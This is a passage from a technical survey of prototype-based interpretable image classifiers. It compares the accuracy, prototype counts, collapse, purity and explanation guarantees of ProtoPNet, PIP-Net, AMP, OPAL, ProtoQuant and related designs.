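The table compares the explanations for the 200 bird species. The count for ProtoPool comes from Schlinge and colleagues.

| Design | To follow one prediction | To understand the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Ten scores and weights for each species compared | 2,000 prototypes |
| ProtoPShare | The scores and weights of each species compared, some of them shared | Fewer than 2,000 prototypes, and the species that share each one |
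| ProtoPool | The slots of each species compared | 205 prototypes, and the species that use each one |
| ProtoTree | One path of up to ten tests | At least 199 tests and their order |

Sharing prototypes mostly helps with the right-hand column. It also makes two similar species quicker to compare, because a prototype they share with equal weights adds the same amount to both scores. If two gull species have ten slots each and share six prototypes with equal weights, a reader can see why the network chose one over the other by checking only the remaining four slots of each.

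These lists leave out weights that link a species to prototypes outside its own set. In the ProtoPNet that Schlinge and colleagues trained, 0.7 percent of the 400,000 weights were nonzero, or about 14 per species. A complete list would therefore have about four more entries than the usual ten.

### The 2025 comparison of three networks

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions on 22 measures, 13 of them new. All three networks had a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid, and the bird photographs were cropped around the bird. Each result is an average over four runs. They also tested ProtoPNet after pruning, which removes prototypes whose nearest patches come from several species.

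| Network | Accuracy on birds (%) | Prototypes in use | Prototypes active per photograph | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 1,892 | 1,262 | 0.19 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 | 0 |

A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score for that photograph. By this measure, two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 82 percent of ProtoPool's are active for a typical bird photograph. The measure ignores the weights, so it counts many prototypes that contribute nothing to the winning species. But it shows that a prototype's presence in these two networks is a matter of degree.

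PIP-Net's softmax pushes each prototype closer to being clearly present or absent. If every patch in a 7 by 7 grid belonged entirely to one prototype, at most 49 prototypes could be active. In practice, 68 are active, so some patches are still split between prototypes. PIP-Net started with 2,048 prototypes, and training removed more than half of them without a separate pruning step.

Pruning ProtoPNet removed 108 prototypes and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the removed prototypes, presumably ones that show background, still contributed significantly to classification. This conclusion needs more evidence, because the drop is smaller than the standard deviation between runs and accuracy rose slightly after pruning on a set of animal photographs.

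ProtoPool did better on cars, where it reached 83.3 percent accuracy with 201 prototypes, compared with 82.6 percent for ProtoPNet with 1,960. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that many car models share parts that colour and shape describe well, such as tyres, while bird species share more complex parts. On the animal photographs, which have ten classes, each network had 50 prototypes and was about 90 percent accurate, but ProtoPool activated three prototypes per photograph and ProtoPNet activated sixteen.

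The other measures mostly favour PIP-Net as well. Its most active prototypes responded to different places in the photograph, whereas ProtoPNet's often responded to the same one. PIP-Net was also the most stable when the researchers slightly changed brightness, contrast and colour and added noise, blur and JPEG compression, partly because its alignment loss encourages this. ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped most with the background, despite the score that was meant to make them more local.

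In every network, a typical prototype matched several body parts across the test photographs, even when its meaning seemed obvious in a single picture. PIP-Net did only slightly better than the others, although its developers had reported high purity. They had measured it only on the ten training patches closest to each prototype, which are the most likely to show the same part.

The accuracies are below those in the original papers, by 5 to 10 percent for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool and by about 8 percent for PIP-Net. Schlinge and colleagues expected this because they had halved the length of the prototype vectors and had not used PIP-Net's usual 28 by 28 grid. They therefore compared the designs under equal but unfavourable conditions, and the ranking could differ under ideal ones.

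### Why prototypes collapse

Prototype collapse occurs when several prototypes of a class converge to the same feature. An explanation that appears to contain ten pieces of evidence may then contain only two or three distinct ones.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute it to neural collapse, in which cross-entropy pulls the features of all images in a class towards a single point late in training. They argue that in the limit all latent patches of a species would be the same vector, and all its prototypes would converge to that vector.

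The argument is probably too strong. Earlier work on neural collapse described one feature vector per image, not one per patch. If all the patches of a bird became identical, every activation map would be flat, but ProtoPNet's maps highlight heads and wings.

A simpler explanation is the training loss. Each prototype of a species raises the correct species' score most when it matches the most distinctive patch, and ProtoPNet has no loss term that keeps prototypes of the same species apart. Some later designs add such a term, but Jia and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy can still outweigh it.

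### Perpendicular prototypes

Jia and colleagues therefore make identical prototypes impossible. Their model, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), starts with ten prototypes per class and requires them to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to each other. If the ten vectors are the columns of a matrix $U_c$, the condition is

$$U_c^{\top}U_c=I$$

The set of all matrices that meet this condition is a Stiefel manifold. After each training step, a correction returns the matrix to the manifold, so the prototypes stay exactly perpendicular. The score for class $c$ is

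$$v_c=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\sigma_{c,k}\ \max_{\mathbf z}\,(\mathbf u_{c,k}\cdot\mathbf z)^2$$

where $\mathbf z$ runs over the latent patches, $\mathbf u_{c,k}$ is a prototype and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is a weight that cannot be negative. Training can reduce a weight to exactly zero, which removes the prototype. Most bird photographs end up activating three prototypes, and most cars four.

Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same place. Suppose the prototypes are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an image has a head patch $(3,3)$ and a wing patch $(1,2)$. The first prototype scores 9 on the head and 1 on the wing, and the second scores 9 and 4, so both respond most strongly to the head. AMP therefore needs two more loss terms, one that concentrates each prototype's response in a small area and one that penalises overlap between the areas.

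Removing the perpendicular constraint lowered accuracy on the bird images from 88.4 to 85.2 percent. It also lowered consistency, which measures how regularly a prototype matches the same annotated body part, from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing the overlap penalty lowered them by only 0.3 and 2.2 points, respectively. These results show that the constraint helps, but not that it does so by addressing neural collapse.

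The constraint loosens the tie between AMP's prototypes and the training data. Replacing the ten perpendicular vectors with real patches would generally make them no longer perpendicular, so AMP keeps the learned vectors and displays the training patch that responds most strongly to each. This resembles the kind of search that Chen and colleagues called post hoc. The score is a squared inner product, so doubling the length of a patch's vector quadruples its score, and the highest-scoring patch need not be the closest to the prototype.

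### Fixed axes and competition between prototypes

OPAL, the model of Carretero and colleagues, fixes the prototypes before training begins. Each species has five, which makes 1,000 for the birds, and each prototype is one axis of a 1,000-dimensional space. The network classifies a photograph as follows:

1. A layer after the backbone computes 1,000 numbers at every grid position, one for each prototype.
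2. A softmax at each position turns these into values that add up to 1.
3. The network keeps each prototype's highest value over all positions and scales the resulting vector to length 1.
4. It chooses the species whose fixed "anchor" is closest to this vector. The anchor has equal values on the species' own five axes and zeros elsewhere.

In the last step, the closest anchor always belongs to the species whose five values have the largest sum, because all anchors have the same length and the scaling affects every species equally. For example, a species with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 has a total of 3.5 and beats any species with a lower total, which a reader can check without any weights.

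The softmax prevents collapse. The peak values of a species' five prototypes add up to at most 1 if they all peak at the same position, but the total can approach 5 if they peak at five different positions. Training therefore pushes a species' prototypes toward different positions.

Carretero and colleagues measured collapse with a score that is 0 when all five prototypes peak at different positions and 100 when they all peak at the same one. Three distinct positions give 50. On the birds, the average was 77.3 without the softmax and 1.7 with it. Both versions had the same perpendicular axes, so perpendicularity alone did very little to prevent collapse here. The axes are perpendicular only in the output space, so the filters that compute two of the coordinates can still be almost identical.

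A low score does not guarantee five different body parts, because neighbouring grid positions can both lie on the head. OPAL's consistency on the birds was 50.5, above the 28.3 that Carretero and colleagues list for ProtoPNet but below the 71.2 for LucidPPN, which uses a separate model to locate the parts.

OPAL trains in one stage with cross-entropy alone, without a projection step. An axis contains no information about birds, so all the learning takes place in the backbone and the filters. In this respect, an OPAL prototype is an ordinary unit with a fixed assignment to a species, and the patches shown for it are examples of what activates it.

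### A codebook for a fixed backbone

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, leave the backbone unchanged and learn a list of typical latent patches, called a codebook. Each latent patch $\mathbf z$ goes to the code $\mathbf c_{q(\mathbf z)}$ that has the most similar direction. The loss then moves that code closer to the patch:

$$L_{\text{codebook}}=\frac1N\sum_{\mathbf z}\|\mathbf z-\mathbf c_{q(\mathbf z)}\|^2$$

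This stage uses no class labels. A second stage trains a layer that can connect any code to any class, with non-negative weights much as in PIP-Net.

Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data. Like $R_2$ in the 2018 autoencoder, the loss keeps every patch near some code. It also pulls each code towards the average of the patches that select it. No step replaces a code with a real patch, so the connection to the data is weaker than in ProtoPNet. A code that no patch selects would not move.

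The explanations can also be long. ProtoQuant classified 87.8 percent of the birds correctly with the whole codebook, but only 67.2 percent when each species was limited to its ten strongest codes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 86.1 percent. The evidence for a species was evidently spread over many codes until fine-tuning concentrated it in ten.

The fixed backbone seems to make the codes stable. In the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues, ProtoQuant with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone lost 1.7 points of accuracy, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet, although ProtoPNet used an older backbone.

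### Accuracy in 2026

The accuracies of the three 2026 models on CUB-200-2011 look easy to rank until one adds the accuracy of the same backbone without prototypes:

| Model | Backbone | Image width (pixels) | With prototypes (%) | Without prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 448 | 88.4 | 85.1 |
| AMP | DenseNet-161 | 448 | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 224 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
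| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 224 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 224 | 82.5 | 84.5 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 224 | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 224 | 80.8 | 72.6 |

AMP has the highest accuracy, but it also uses the largest images, and iNaturalist's wildlife photographs suit a test on birds. AMP and OPAL crop the photographs to the bird, while ProtoQuant trains on random crops. The original ProtoPNet reached 84.0 percent with AMP's best backbone and image size, compared with 79.2 percent with ResNet-34 in 2019. Changing the backbone and image size thus improved ProtoPNet by about as much as AMP then improved on it.

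Carretero and colleagues emphasise that OPAL outperforms ordinary networks with the same backbone, which is true of the networks they trained themselves. However, Janusz and colleagues obtained 88.4 percent from an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, 4.2 points more than Carretero and colleagues did and 2.8 points more than OPAL. The two groups' ResNet-50 baselines are almost 12 points apart. OPAL's advantage may therefore be partly due to a training procedure that suits it better than it suits an ordinary classifier.

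Specialised classifiers without prototypes are still slightly ahead. The best one in the comparison by Jia and colleagues reached 89.2 percent with the same ResNet-50 as AMP, less than a percentage point above AMP.

Prototype networks used to perform poorly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. ProtoQuant reached 82.9 percent accuracy with a large ConvNeXt, compared with 84.1 percent for the same network without prototypes. It reached 80.1 percent with a vision transformer, compared with 80.7 percent without prototypes, and lost 3 points with ResNet-50. OPAL reached 76.1 percent with ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.6 points below its baseline. The general objection that prototype layers greatly reduce accuracy is therefore no longer convincing, at least for classifying photographs.

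### The number and quality of prototypes

Elhadri and colleagues started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 53 from leading venues, 42 of them about images. They sorted the difficulties these papers mention and concluded that the main problem is the number and quality of the prototypes. In their view, pooling, merging and trees reduce redundancy but do not show how many prototypes a task needs. A small set is easier to read, but a larger one can give each prototype a clearer meaning.

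In later experiments, too, no single number of prototypes was best. OPAL's accuracy on the birds was 81.3 percent with one prototype per species, 85.2 with three, 85.6 with five and 84.5 with ten. With ten, a few prototypes drifted to uninformative areas or to the background. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, one prototype per class did as well as three and slightly better than five or ten. A larger codebook barely changed ProtoQuant's accuracy, which was 87.7 percent with 4,000 codes and 87.4 with 128,000.

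Accuracy can guide the choice of how many prototypes to use, but their quality has to be measured separately, and the existing measures disagree. The table shows purity on test photographs, as Janusz and colleagues list it, and consistency from Carretero and colleagues. Both are meant to be high when a prototype keeps to one annotated body part.

| Design | Purity (0 to 1) | Consistency (0 to 100) |
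|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | 28.3 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 | 9.9 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 | 35.7 |
| ProtoTree | 0.14 | 16.4 |
| PIP-Net | 0.93 | 49.8 |

Merging prototypes barely changes their purity but greatly reduces their consistency, while drawing them from a common pool lowers purity and raises consistency. PIP-Net scores best on both measures of prototype quality, but its purity fell to 0.34 when Janusz and colleagues gave it a 7 by 7 grid and froze most of its backbone.

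Even the same measure can give very different results. Jia and colleagues report a consistency of 56.0 for ProtoPNet on the birds, twice the value that Carretero and colleagues list, although both papers follow the same earlier protocol. Elhadri and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation among the field's open problems, and suggest that such problems may be one reason the number of new papers has fallen since 2023.

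## What the prototype layer explains and what it leaves out

A reader who has a part-prototype network's latent patches, prototypes and weights can reproduce the network's answer exactly by redoing the comparison and the weighted sum with a calculator. The reader can also inspect the arithmetic of the backbone, which produces the latent patches, but it consists of millions of multiplications whose intermediate results have no names.

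ProtoPNet's scoring sheet for the woodpecker therefore starts partway through the calculation. The head scored 6.499 because a latent patch lay very close to a prototype, but the sheet doesn't show why the backbone put the patch there. If one backbone placed heads by crown colour and another by feather texture, but both produced the same latent patches for this photograph, the two scoring sheets would be identical. The networks might still score a woodpecker with a faded crown differently.

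Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable because they depend on opaque encodings. That conclusion is too broad, since readers can inspect both the comparison with the prototypes and the weighted sum of the resulting similarity scores. They can also inspect the weighted sum in the last layer of an ordinary classifier, so the prototype layer's contribution is to attach a training example to each term.

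### Rotating the latent space

It is tempting to look for meaning in the latent patches themselves. If a prototype stands for a red head and its second coordinate is large, perhaps that coordinate measures redness. Distances cannot support such a reading, because they stay the same when all latent patches and prototypes rotate together. If $R$ is the rotation matrix, then $R^{\top}R=I$, and

$$\|R\mathbf z-R\mathbf p\|^2=(\mathbf z-\mathbf p)^{\top}R^{\top}R\,(\mathbf z-\mathbf p)=\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p\|^2$$

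For example, a turn of about 53 degrees moves the point $(x,y)$ to $(0.6x-0.8y,\ 0.8x+0.6y)$. The table applies it to one latent patch and two prototypes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Latent patch | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Prototype A | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| Prototype B | (5, 1) | (2.2, 4.6) |
| Squared distance from the patch to A | 5 | 5 |
| Squared distance from the patch to B | 9 | 9 |

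Before the rotation, the patch and prototype B differ only in their first coordinate. Someone who believed that this coordinate measures redness would conclude that the patch matches B in everything else. After the rotation, they differ in both coordinates, by 1.8 and 2.4. Yet ProtoPNet would give the same similarity scores, activation maps and predictions. Projection would select the same training patches, and the training loss would be the same, because all of these depend on the latent patches only through their distances to the prototypes.

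A rotation also leaves cosine similarity unchanged, because it preserves the inner product of two vectors and their lengths. The patch and prototype A have an inner product of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.71 both before and after the rotation. ProtoFlow is an exception because its prototypes have a separate spread along each coordinate, so rotating only the encodings and the means would change the result.

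A backbone may be unable to produce the rotated encoding. The encoders of the 2018 autoencoder and ProtoPNet end with a sigmoid, which keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1. Rotating the point $(1,1)$ by 45 degrees about the origin gives $(0, 1.41)$, which a sigmoid cannot output. But encodings within 0.5 of the centre of this range can still rotate freely around that centre. The limit might also make training favour certain axes, and the Network Dissection experiments suggest that ordinary training pushes nameable concepts towards single units. Individual coordinates may therefore have meanings, but comparing encodings with prototypes does not reveal them.

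A prototype labels a point in latent space, not an axis. Its picture shows what lies at that point, but not what each of the point's 128 or more coordinates represents.

### Aligning axes with chosen concepts

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, name the axes with the help of labelled examples. Concept whitening replaces a normalisation layer inside an ordinary image classifier with two operations:

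1. Whitening shifts, rescales and mixes the coordinates so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated.
2. A rotation then turns the encodings so that, for example, pictures of airplanes get high values on one axis and pictures of beds on another.

Whitened encodings remain whitened under any rotation, so the method is free to choose the one that suits the concepts. If $X_j$ contains $n_j$ example pictures of concept $j$, $\psi(x)$ is the whitened encoding of picture $x$, and $\mathbf q_j$ is the axis for the concept, the rotation maximises

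$$\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\in X_j}\mathbf q_j\cdot\psi(x)$$

with all axes perpendicular and of length 1. Training alternates between this goal and the usual classification loss, adjusting the rotation once every 20 minibatches.

Whitening matters because directions can be misleading in an ordinary latent space. If airplanes cluster around $(10, 11)$ and beds around $(11, 10)$, both clusters lie in almost the same direction from the origin. Subtracting the mean moves them to $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, which are in opposite directions. Chen, Bei and Rudin divided the average cosine similarity between pictures of different concepts by the average between pictures of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. A network trained to classify the concepts along its axes, but without whitening, still had a ratio of 0.85.

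On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, the method changed the accuracy of four networks by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points after one extra pass through the training data.

A named axis can still represent something simpler than its name. In the network's second layer, the pictures with the highest values on the "airplane" axis generally showed white or grey objects on a blue background. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. In the sixteenth layer, the top pictures showed the intended objects. The label is only the concept that the rotation was meant to align with the axis, so someone still has to check what the axis responds to.

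Concept whitening also lets researchers test whether the classifier uses an axis. Chen, Bei and Rudin shuffled the values on one axis among the test pictures and measured how much the loss increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the classifier worse at recognizing airfields but made almost no difference for bedrooms.

The main experiments named three or seven axes at a time and left the rest unnamed. The method also requires uncorrelated axes, although concepts such as airplanes and skies usually appear together. The paper suggests relaxing this requirement by giving each group of related concepts several axes that may correlate with each other.

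PIP-Net ties its prototypes to axes in another way, by making every channel of the backbone's output a prototype. *Beyond $L_2$* therefore describes each of PIP-Net's prototypes as a dimension of the latent space. The softmax output depends on the choice of axes. If a patch has values of $(2, 0)$ before the softmax, it belongs to the first prototype with a probability of 0.88. The rotation used above turns the values into $(1.2, 1.6)$, which lowers that probability to 0.40, and the patch now belongs mainly to the second prototype. PIP-Net's axes therefore have a definite role in the classification, but they have no names, and a reader has to infer their meaning from example patches.

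### Whether a prototype can mix several concepts

A prototype is a single point, usually shown with one picture, but it can match several kinds of things. Every patch close enough to that point gets a high score, and the backbone can place both a red head and a red wing near it. Janusz and colleagues' purity scores for birds suggest that this mixing is common in ProtoPNet, where the most common body part typically appears in fewer than half of the patches that match a prototype. PIP-Net's prototypes are much purer, but not when most of its backbone is frozen, so making each channel a prototype does not ensure purity.

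Chen, Bei and Rudin measure purity differently, by how reliably pictures of the target concept score higher on an axis than pictures of 79 other concepts. Concept whitening's axes were generally purer than the best single unit of a standard network. An axis could still respond to something else common in pictures of its concept, such as sky in pictures of airplanes.

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, looked for mixed prototypes in a language model. A standard transformer passes information between words through self-attention, which compares every word with the earlier ones. Their model, ProtoT, instead sends the information through 32 channels in each layer, and each channel has a prototype. For the encoded word (or piece of a word) $\mathbf x_j$, the share that goes into channel $k$ is

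$$w_{jk}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf x_j\cdot\mathbf p_k/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{32}\exp(\mathbf x_j\cdot\mathbf p_l/\tau)}$$

where $\mathbf p_k$ is the prototype and $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the model chooses between channels. Each channel keeps a running average of what it receives, in which older words gradually lose weight. A second comparison with the prototypes determines how much the current word reads from each channel. Since several topics in one channel would blur together in the average, training has a reason to separate them.

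ProtoT's prototypes are freely learned vectors, and no projection step replaces them with real examples. They are closer to ordinary units than ProtoPNet's prototypes are. As with ordinary units, a person has to work out what they mean from the inputs that activate them most.

To do this at scale, Yordanov and colleagues gave the large language model GPT-5.1 the ten text passages that most strongly activated each prototype. The model named the main theme and counted the unrelated themes. It also rated, from 1 to 10, how clearly the main theme stood apart and how many passages contained it.

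They did the same for the attention heads of a standard transformer of equal depth and width, and for features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a trained model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 4,096 entries per layer. They used random passages as a baseline.

| What the passages activate | Clarity of the main theme | Coverage | Number of themes |
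|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| Autoencoder features, highest variance | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Autoencoder features, highest frequency | 5.52 | 7.47 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Nothing (random passages) | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

The prototypes did best, but they still averaged almost four themes each. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that some prototypes mix concepts and that the prototype labels are approximations. The prototypes averaged about half a theme fewer than the best autoencoder features, with no real difference in coverage. This difference is probably not due to chance, since each average covers 384 prototypes or features, but it depends on which features were chosen. Yordanov and colleagues say they favoured the autoencoders by picking 32 particularly active features per layer. However, features that are active very often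 may be less specific than most, which would have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.

Switching off a prototype gives more direct evidence of what it does. One prototype in ProtoT, labelled "female", responded to words such as "women" and "girls". When Yordanov and colleagues blocked information from entering its channel, the probability of "women" fell by 16.6 percent of its original value in the sentence that had activated the prototype most strongly. In the four other sentences they report for this word, the probability changed by between −2.3 and +3.5 percent. The label therefore describes what activates the prototype better than it predicts the prototype's effect in a new sentence.

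ProtoT also predicts text worse than the standard transformer. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, was 29.5, compared with the transformer's 25.8.

### When the top prototypes do not settle the answer

Even where every prototype has a clear meaning, a short list of them may not determine the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, demonstrate this with an invented network that distinguishes two species of penguin. The names of its five prototypes are only there to help the reader:

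| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin gets 47 points and the royal penguin 115. An explanation that shows only the best match would include only the royal beak's score of 8. If the emperor beak had scored 6 and the emperor neck patch 7, that explanation would still be true, but the emperor would win by 137 points to 115.

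An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the encoding that guarantees the prediction. If $\phi$ stands for those facts, $f(x)$ for the encoding of image $x$, and $c$ for the predicted class, then

$$\text{for every image } x:\quad \phi(f(x))\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the network predicts } c$$

For the penguins, one additional similarity score is enough to make the prediction certain. Suppose the royal beak scores 8, the emperor neck patch scores 3, and no other prototype scores more than 3. In the case most favourable to the emperor, the emperor beak and the black back each score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. Even then, the emperor has 81 points and the royal penguin has 95.

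The additional fact concerns a feature of the emperor penguin. The guarantee depends on this fact because it limits the evidence for the wrong species, but an explanation that lists only evidence for the predicted species would leave it out.

The general procedure, which Soria and colleagues call top-k, adds prototypes in order of their similarity scores. After each one, it checks whether any other class could still win in its most favourable case within the remaining limits, and it stops when none could.

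ProtoPNet's woodpecker example shows why explaining a classification takes so long with 200 species. The three prototypes printed for the correct species contribute 16.9 points, and the lowest of their similarity scores is 3.89. An explanation that stopped there would not rule out another species whose ten prototypes all score 3.89 too. At a typical weight of 1.07, those ten would contribute about 42 points.

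Another procedure uses the geometry of the latent space, where one known distance limits many others. If a patch is 1 away from prototype A, and A is 5 away from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from B. On CIFAR-10, where each image has a single latent patch, this method needed 8.7 distances on average, compared with 41.4 similarity scores for top-k. With a 7 by 7 grid, it has to limit the distances for each of the 49 patches separately, and the sets of distances become much larger.

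### How large the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven data sets. With top-k, a guarantee took 239 prototypes on average for the birds of CUB-200-2011, 25 for Stanford Cars and 9 for MNIST. The follow-up paper, *Beyond $L_2$*, extends the method to other architectures. This table gives the average number of prototypes in its top-k explanations, with the share of all prototypes for the birds in the last column:

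| Architecture | Birds | Flowers | Cats and dogs | Share for birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 | 16 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 257 | 63 | 5 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – | 31 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 | 2 |

The TesNet value for cats and dogs is calculated from its reported share of 4.4 percent, assuming ten prototypes for each of the 37 breeds. Attempts to train ProtoPool on flowers and on cats and dogs failed.

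PIP-Net has by far the shortest explanations for birds, because its weights are sparse and non-negative, so a prototype left out of the explanation can raise the scores of only a few other classes. On the other two data sets, a procedure designed for such weights shortened PIP-Net's explanations to 103 and 30 prototypes. The procedure starts with every prototype that has a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which determines that class's score exactly. ProtoPool's explanations are short mainly because it has few prototypes in total, and its explanations include almost a third of those prototypes.

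These numbers describe particular trained networks better than designs. The two papers come from the same group and their bird ProtoPNets are about equally accurate, yet the average sizes are 239 and 314. Sizes also vary between photographs. For TesNet on birds, the average is 58 and the standard deviation is 156, so many photographs must need far fewer prototypes than the average and a few need hundreds.

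The ten or fewer prototypes that ProtoPNet usually displays are therefore generally too few to guarantee its prediction. Soria and colleagues go further and call nearly all of the original explanations misleading for the networks they used, but their averages don't establish that. On Stanford Cars, correct predictions needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten or fewer may have been enough for many of them.

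A guarantee must hold for every combination of similarity scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. Ten prototypes might be enough to predict the network's answer for almost all real photographs, and testing this would show how misleading the short display is in practice. But a reader who sees only the top ten cannot tell whether a prediction is one of the exceptions.

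Explanations were longer for wrong predictions than for correct ones, averaging 352 prototypes versus 217 on the birds and 141 versus 12 on the cars. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty. This is plausible, because fewer prototypes can be left out of the explanation when the predicted class has a narrow lead, but the lead itself is much easier to compute.

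They also argue that the large sets reveal something about prototype networks rather than a weakness of their method, but concede that people can hardly use an explanation with thousands of entries. Pruning or merging prototypes would shorten the sets.

Even a complete set of facts about the similarities guarantees the network's answer only given the image's encoding. The guarantee covers every image whose latent patches have the listed similarities, but it doesn't show what those images look like. Such a guarantee would also be valid for the photographs that Hoffmann and colleagues altered, in which a head prototype matched a bird's stomach.
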